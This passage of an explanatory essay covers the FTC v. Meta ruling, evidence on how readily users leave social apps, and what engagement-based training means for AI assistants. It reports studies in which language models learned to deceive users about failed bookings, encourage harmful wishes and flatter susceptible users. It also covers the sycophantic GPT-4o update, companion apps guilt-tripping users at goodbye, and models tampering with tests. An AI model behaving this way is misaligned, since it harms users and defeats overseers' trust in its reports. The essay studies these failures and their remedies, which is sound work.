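How easily users can switch was central to an antitrust lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Meta in 2020. The agency argued that Meta had a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had preserved it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. He found that TikTok and YouTube compete with Facebook and Instagram for users' time, and that Meta therefore has no monopoly.

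The ruling came on November 18, 2025, and the FTC announced an appeal on January 20, 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026). In its announcement, the FTC maintained that Meta had held an illegal monopoly for more than a decade. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October the agency was still asking the appeals court to revive the case.

The legal question was whether Meta has a monopoly now, so the ruling doesn't settle whether competition makes its apps good for people, but some of the evidence is relevant to that question. Meta's surveys show that users' opinions of Facebook and Instagram have fallen over the years, but people don't use the apps less. The FTC argued that dissatisfied users had nowhere else to go, but the judge concluded that the surveys mainly measure the company's reputation. For example, scores rose when Mark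 Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they differ widely between countries where the apps are identical.

These facts support the judge's reading, but the surveys alone can't rule out that dissatisfied people keep using the apps out of habit.

The judge also relied on a test in which Meta withheld Reels, its short videos, from some Instagram users. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. They had told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but the judge gave more weight to their behavior. The lower quitting rate is better evidence of a benefit than the extra time, though habit could also explain it.

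### Where the time goes

In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) examine what people do when they cut back on Facebook or Instagram. They disclose that they worked for Meta in the FTC case but state that Meta did not fund the paper. Evidence that users readily switch to other kinds of app helped Meta's argument.

In 2023, researchers offered a random half of 3,500 Facebook users $4 for each hour they cut from their use of the app over four weeks. They did the same with 2,768 Instagram users. All participants had Android phones, which recorded the time spent on each app. After the first week, the payments had reduced daily use by 56 minutes on Facebook and 35 minutes on Instagram, compared with the control groups.

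| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Everything else | 19% | 7% |

Random assignment makes it hard for an interested party to slant the basic results, but the individual shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for time off the phone runs from about 21% to 58% for Facebook and from roughly zero to 59% for Instagram. Time off the phone also includes time on computers and televisions, so not all of it was spent sleeping or with friends.

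In Ichihashi and Kim's model, when attention is scarce, a platform can gain it only by taking it from competitors. If new minutes on Facebook come from the same places that lost minutes go to, well over a third come from outside the phone. Attention is then partly scarce and partly expandable, so it is unclear from the model whether more competition would make apps less addictive. The 13% of time that moves from Instagram to Facebook also limits the threat of exit, because Meta still earns money from it.

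The experiment measures where people go when someone pays them to cut back. People who leave because they are unhappy with an app might make different choices.

### Users barely respond to ads

Advertising only slightly reduces the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram, which suggests that users don't readily leave when a platform gets worse. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a random group of Facebook users. Goodman and colleagues found that in January 2023 these users spent only 9% more time on Facebook, or 2 minutes a day, than people who saw the normal number of ads. The gap on Instagram was about 4%. They estimate that a 10% increase in ads reduces time spent by about 0.9% on Facebook and 0.4% on Instagram.

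An experiment with academic funding had a similar result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 US Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension hid 82% of ads. Over six weeks, those users spent only 6% more time on Facebook, with little sign that they moved to or from sites such as X and Reddit. The payment they would need to give up Facebook for four weeks didn't change either. The small effect on use was still stable after 19 weeks.

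People may hardly mind the ads, or they may keep using Facebook however much worse it gets. Two findings favor the first explanation. Hiding ads didn't make people value Facebook more, and time on Facebook eventually fell by 13% when the extension replaced targeted ads with ads meant for other people, so users do respond to some changes in quality. None of these tests measured how people respond to recommendations that harm them.

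Meta also adjusts the number of ads for each person. Evidence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia showed that it gives more ads to users whose time on the apps it expects to fall least in response. The option to leave therefore protects only the users who are likely to use it. A recommender that learned each user's probability of leaving could similarly show more harmful content to those least likely to leave, which would give people with the strongest habits the least protection.

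### Staying because others stay

Some people can't leave without losing touch with friends. Goodman and colleagues cite Bursztyn and colleagues (2024), who found that Facebook users benefit from other people's use. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) compared one person losing access to TikTok while others kept it with a ban that applied to everyone. The value people placed on alternative apps rose more under the ban, presumably because their friends would be moving too.

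This dependence can create a *collective trap*, in which everyone stays even though they would all be better off if everyone left. Suppose an app leaves each student in a class the equivalent of $10 a month worse off, because the sleep they lose outweighs the app's benefits. A student who quits alone misses every plan the others make and is $40 a month worse off than if the app didn't exist. Each student would have to be paid $30 a month to quit alone, but would pay up to $10 a month for the whole class to quit.

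Payments to individuals can therefore give a misleading picture of an app's value. Goodman and colleagues estimate from their payment experiment that Facebook gives the average user a net benefit of about $3.40 a day and Instagram about $2.10. But participants cut back while most of their friends didn't, so the estimates measure what the apps are worth to someone whose friends use them. They could be positive even if most users would be better off with nobody using the apps. Bursztyn and colleagues' results, as Goodman and colleagues describe them, show that people's choices depend on one another. They don't show that most users would be better off without the apps, since the ordinary benefits of having friends on the same network would produce similar results.

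A patient company gains from this dependence either way, because it makes each user less likely to leave.

### Would software agents make leaving easier?

Instead of committing to one platform, people could have a software agent compare several of them for every request. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model such agents. Each platform offers one item, whose true value to the user, r, is between 0 and 1. The platform can exaggerate this value in its description:

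reported value = r + λ(1 − r)

With λ = 0 descriptions are accurate, and with λ = 1 every item sounds perfect. If agents believe the descriptions, there is an equilibrium in which every platform chooses λ = 1. The agents then can't tell good items from bad ones and pick at random.

Zheng and colleagues therefore have each agent estimate how much each platform exaggerates to its user and subtract that estimate from the platform's claims. After the user consumes an item, the agent compares the item's true value with the description and moves its estimate part of the way toward the gap. If a platform repeatedly describes items worth 0.6 as perfect (1.0), the gap is 0.4. An agent that starts at zero and moves 20% of the way each time subtracts 0.08 after one such item, 0.14 after two, and about 0.36 after ten.

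The agent learns about a platform only by choosing it, so the number of recommendations needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's original platform always offers items worth 0.6, and an agent adds 31 more platforms. One offers items worth 1 and the rest offer worthless items, but all 31 claim to be perfect. Over the first 16 recommendations, the user gets an average value of at most 0.1, compared with 0.6 from staying on the original platform.

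The simulations gave mixed results. In an artificial market, users with agents were worse off than on their original platform after 64 recommendations. After 4,096, they were ahead by an average of 0.048, though about a third were still worse off. Reaching 4,096 recommendations would take three weeks for someone who sees 200 items a day, but almost 80 years at one purchase a week. In a market based on Amazon products, the records made agents better at choosing, but the average user did no better than on the original platform. When Zheng and colleagues estimated value from product ratings instead of similarity to the user's interests, the average user gained.

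Such agents could make clickbait much easier to avoid, because they would choose a different platform next time if one exaggerated, without the user having to close an account. But in the model, the agent learns an item's exact value as soon as the user has consumed it. An agent that relied on immediate ratings would miss harm that appears months later. It would also keep sending Bob back to the platform that converted him, since he now rates its videos highly.

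An agent might help Ben more by enforcing a bedtime he had chosen in advance, much as the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment held phone users to their earlier choices. Collective traps would be harder to solve because each agent in the model acts for only one person. It can fetch a video from another platform, but it can't move that person's friends there.

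## What follows for training AI assistants?

Researchers increasingly train the large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT with rewards that arrive after many steps, so the dispute about recommenders seems to apply to them too. How far it applies depends on where the reward comes from.

### Two meanings of "long-horizon training"

People use "long-horizon training" to mean either training on long tasks or training for long relationships. In a long task, a coding assistant might run 300 commands in a day before automated tests check whether its program works. In a long relationship, a companion chatbot might talk to the same person every evening for a year and be rewarded based on how the person rates the conversations or whether they come back.

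The discount factor doesn't distinguish them. At γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is about 333 steps, which is a day's work if each step is a command and eleven months if each step is an evening's conversation. The rewards have different forms:

Task: E[γᵀ v(x)]

Relationship: E[Σ γᵗ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

In the first formula, x is the finished work, T is the number of steps it took, and v is a fixed test. In the second, θₜ is the user's cognitive state at time t, which determines how much each reply is worth. An assistant can raise the second total by changing the user, but that doesn't make a broken program pass its tests. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that the changed user supplies the reward, so it is relevant to an assistant's relationship with a user.

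| | Reward from a fixed check | Reward from the user's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | A math answer matches the known solution | The user clicks thumbs-up |
| Many steps | A program passes its tests after a day's work | The user returns every week for a year |

Long tasks have their own problems, such as a model learning to tamper with the tests, but those problems don't require influencing a user.

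Some requests could fall in either column. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up content. Rewarding the assistant for her blood pressure readings instead would remove this incentive to soothe her.

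### How an assistant differs from a feed

An AI assistant has more ways to influence someone than a recommender has. A recommender can only choose among posts that other people have made, while an assistant writes each reply for one person, so it can argue with them, flatter them and answer their objections. People also tell an assistant directly about their fears and plans, which a recommender has to infer from clicks, and the assistant may remember them in later conversations.

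Other differences reduce the incentive. Users can check much of an assistant's work, for example by running the code it wrote. Many also pay a flat subscription, so a user who finishes sooner pays the same but uses less computing power. In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, companies that charge a subscription and earn nothing from attention choose not to be addictive.

But subscribers have to renew, so a company that sells subscriptions still cares about retention. AI companies can also earn revenue from advertising. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes advertising as part of the company's business and reports record numbers of daily and weekly users.

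Companion chatbots are the AI assistants most similar to recommenders. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts general assistants, whose sessions end once they answer a question, with companions, which are built around a continuing relationship. A companion produces no finished work to test, so the company has to judge it mostly by how users react.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

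*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when users' ratings are its reward. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations as those users might. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

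| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The short-term results of the harmful option | Leave out its drawbacks |
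| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed most of it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

As in the recommender simulations, the researchers designed users who would reward manipulation. They argue that only a few real users need to be like this for the problem to arise. To test this, they repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

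An example with invented numbers shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users approve of 50% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones, while everyone else approves of 80% of honest replies and 30% of flattering ones. Overall approval is 79.4% if the assistant is honest with everyone, 31.2% if it flatters everyone, and 80.2% if it flatters only the susceptible users. A company that watched the average would see a small improvement and no sign of trouble from the other users.

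The booking setting shows that a checkable task doesn't help if whoever gives the reward can't check it. Whether the ticket exists is a matter of fact, but the simulated user couldn't see the tool's error message and gave the assistant good ratings when it lied about the booking.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the study is evidence that short horizons can produce manipulation. A longer horizon might remove some of it, since a traveler without a ticket will eventually find out and complain. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. They think better training methods would make manipulation over long horizons more effective, but their experiments don't establish this.

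The remedies tested worked only partly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on public safety tests but had little effect in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second language model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about the ticket in the booking setting. But the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

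### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Real users' ratings contributed to this behavior, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, much as X's feed adds up weighted predictions. The sycophantic update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

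Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher weighted total only if ratings carry more than half of the weight. A modest change in the weighting can therefore change which behavior training favors.

OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It found that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they generally did.

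OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. Users of this version were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

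In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But the sycophantic version also did better on daily return, which is a slower metric than a thumbs-up. A longer test might have reversed the result, as some of Facebook's did. Many people complained publicly about the update within days, but that doesn't show they would have stopped using ChatGPT.

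OpenAI also chose the update in a way that resembles Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, where selecting between myopic learners produced behavior that brought later rewards. Engineers made many versions of the model, kept a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those on real users. Even if the reward in training covers only one reply, a company that picks the version with the most returning users selects for whatever made them return.

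OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. Such cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates came from a sample of conversations after August 2025, when a less flattering model had become the default. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, but such small shares of users hardly affect an average rating or return rate.

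Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had already studied emotional use of ChatGPT by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used it most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company that takes heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would misjudge these users.

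### Longer conversations or more returns

Chai, a companion app, published an experiment that compares conversation length with retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) left the chatbot's language model unchanged and added a second model to choose its replies. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the second model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

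The researchers built three versions of the scoring model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for another, and the third whether both would happen. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a further group had no scoring model.

| Replies chosen to make the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
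|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last version would have raised that to about 13%. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points, which could account for the difference between the last two versions, but the difference between the first and the last is too large for them to explain.

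A company that judged the versions by conversation length would have chosen the one of the three that retained the fewest users. This supports the argument for slower metrics. But the scoring models looked only a message or two ahead, so a nearly myopic system can raise retention over a month without planning for it.

Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the goal and don't measure whether users were better off. Fewer rejected replies probably means better replies, but people can also return to a companion because they have become dependent on it. Choosing replies that users were likely to give four stars, the top rating, hardly changed conversation length, while avoiding one-star replies raised it by 8.7%.

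### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them, and more often in longer conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user wants to stop.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model posing as a user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss.

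| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its result fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. The audit can't show how the other apps came to behave this way. Companies may have trained their models for engagement, but a model can also learn clingy dialogue from fiction, and on some apps users write the characters themselves.

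In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. When the reply was a polite goodbye, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the reply mentioned "one more thing" to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the reply was a plea not to go, they stayed for 42 seconds. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time, but curiosity and anger explained part of the extra activity. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

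A further experiment found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to leave the app and criticize it to others. As in the lost-trust argument, a system with a long enough horizon might therefore learn to let people go. However, these effects were strongest for needy or coercive replies, so a system trained on retention could stop begging but still tease "one more thing", the tactic that held people longest. This evidence is limited because participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had just met, and an intention to leave an app is weaker evidence than actually leaving.

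### Rewards from later in the conversation

A single reply can look helpful and still waste the user's time. If someone asks for a program without specifying what it should do, a model trained on immediate ratings tends to guess, because a complete answer looks better than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each reply by how the conversation goes afterwards.

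During training, a language model plays a user with a goal g, such as writing a particular article. After the assistant drafts a reply m, the simulation continues the conversation for up to w more turns, several times over. The reply's score is the average result:

score(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, next w turns | g)]

R = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a known solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model judges interactivity. In the experiments, w was between 1 and 3.

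In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model assumes the user also wants to delete common words such as "the", and its final program is wrong. The model trained with later turns asks a question first, and its program passes every test. A judge that rates only how helpful the first reply looks prefers the guess, because it seems more complete. The question scores clearly higher when later turns are included.

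On three kinds of simulated task, the method raised task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best comparison model. In a test with 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Chai's scoring model, by contrast, made conversations longer, so a reward based on later turns can increase or reduce the time people spend with an assistant, depending on what it measures.

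The method also has a drawback. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%.

The simulated user also keeps the same goal throughout, so the assistant can't raise its reward by changing what the user wants. The method therefore mostly avoids the critics' main objection, but only because training involves no real users. An assistant trained this way might still change real users as a side effect, and the simulation would not reveal it. Because the simulation lasts only a few turns, it also can't reveal harm that takes months to develop.

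Later work has tried to make the simulated users more realistic. *UserRL* (2025) found that scoring a whole conversation worked better than scoring each turn in detail. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training over several turns consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated user was human-like enough.

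*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) goes further and takes the reward from the simulated user instead of an outside judge. Its assistants met more requirements on a fairly objective checklist than those trained with the judge, and used much less computing power. But if simulated users become realistic enough to be flattered, a reward based on their reactions would reward an assistant for flattering them.

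### Ratings after the outcome

Users can also rate a reply after they have seen its consequences. If a shopping assistant falsely tells someone that a camera is waterproof, the buyer may give it a good rating that day and a bad one after the first swim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *RLHS* by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. The assistant then gains less from raising false expectations, because the rating no longer depends on the evaluator's forecast.

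The method needs either a long wait or a good simulation, and it relies on the judgment of a person who may have changed in the meantime. The camera buyer would rate the lie badly in hindsight because they still want a waterproof camera. But hindsight ratings wouldn't reveal the harm to Alice, who no longer minds eating badly and would rate her assistant highly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the one that scores by the user's final evaluation has the same weakness.

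### Foresight without later rewards

Critics of long horizons can accept that an assistant should think ahead and still object to rewarding it for what happens later. MONA, a method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, encourages foresight without rewarding later outcomes by training an agent on an overseer's approval of each step. A reviewer could approve a clarifying question because it will probably save the user time, without waiting to see whether the user is pleased or comes back. Because the user's later reactions don't affect the reward, the assistant has no incentive to make the user easier to please next month.

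Shortening the horizon is not enough if the rating still comes from the user. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate people within one or two turns, so much of the protection has to come from the overseer's independent judgment. Their filtering experiment suggests that this judgment could also fail. The second language model recognized harmful replies in the therapy setting fairly well but often missed subtler ones in the booking setting, and an overseer with the same weakness would approve them.

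*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant without ratings to write only the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the real choices to the user. The training data come from people's past work. At each point in a document, the method takes the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the next four lines of a program have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 40%, each given the lines before it. The first three together have a probability of 68%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 27%. The assistant learns to stop after three lines, because the fourth involves a decision. This method doesn't infer the user's goal or reward the assistant for the user's later reactions. But it can't do much for someone who wants advice on the decision itself, or who would benefit from an idea they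 wouldn't have had on their own.

### Training across sessions

Some recent work extends training beyond a single conversation. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an assistant to write notes about a user's preferences at the end of each session, for use in later ones. Its reward is

R = coverage + format

where coverage measures how completely the notes record the preferences the user insisted on, without inventing any. A language model makes that judgment. The assistant's memory spans many sessions, but the reward for a set of notes depends only on the session that has just ended. It gains nothing from giving the user new preferences that are easier to satisfy later. Another model could of course use accurate notes to manipulate someone.

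*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations, using people's comments and their long-term history with an assistant. The experiments used a fixed dataset, but the paper recommends continually updating a deployed model from its own interactions. That would make assistants more like recommenders, because their training data would include the effects of their own influence on users. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, repeated retraining can also make a one-step recommender behave like a system that plans ahead, provided it predicts a long-term metric.

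None of these methods directly rewards an assistant based on whether a real person returns weeks later. Chai came closest, by choosing between scoring models based on 30-day user retention.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), published a few months after the sycophancy failure, stated that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how often they come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The company began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions and promised to improve how it measures long-term usefulness.

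Recommender companies also treat users coming back as evidence that a product is useful. In both cases, people may return for other reasons. For example, someone may use ChatGPT every day because it agrees with them.

Two months later, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, because the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

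OpenAI has a goal of bringing users back daily, but none of these accounts describes return visits as part of the reward its models receive in training. They do describe daily return as an important measure in deciding which version to release, which is enough to favor versions that bring people back. The goal also conflicts with part of what OpenAI wants from the product. OpenAI said in August that ChatGPT can now book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user is outside the app. If the assistant succeeds in saving someone a daily visit this way, the number of daily active users falls by one.
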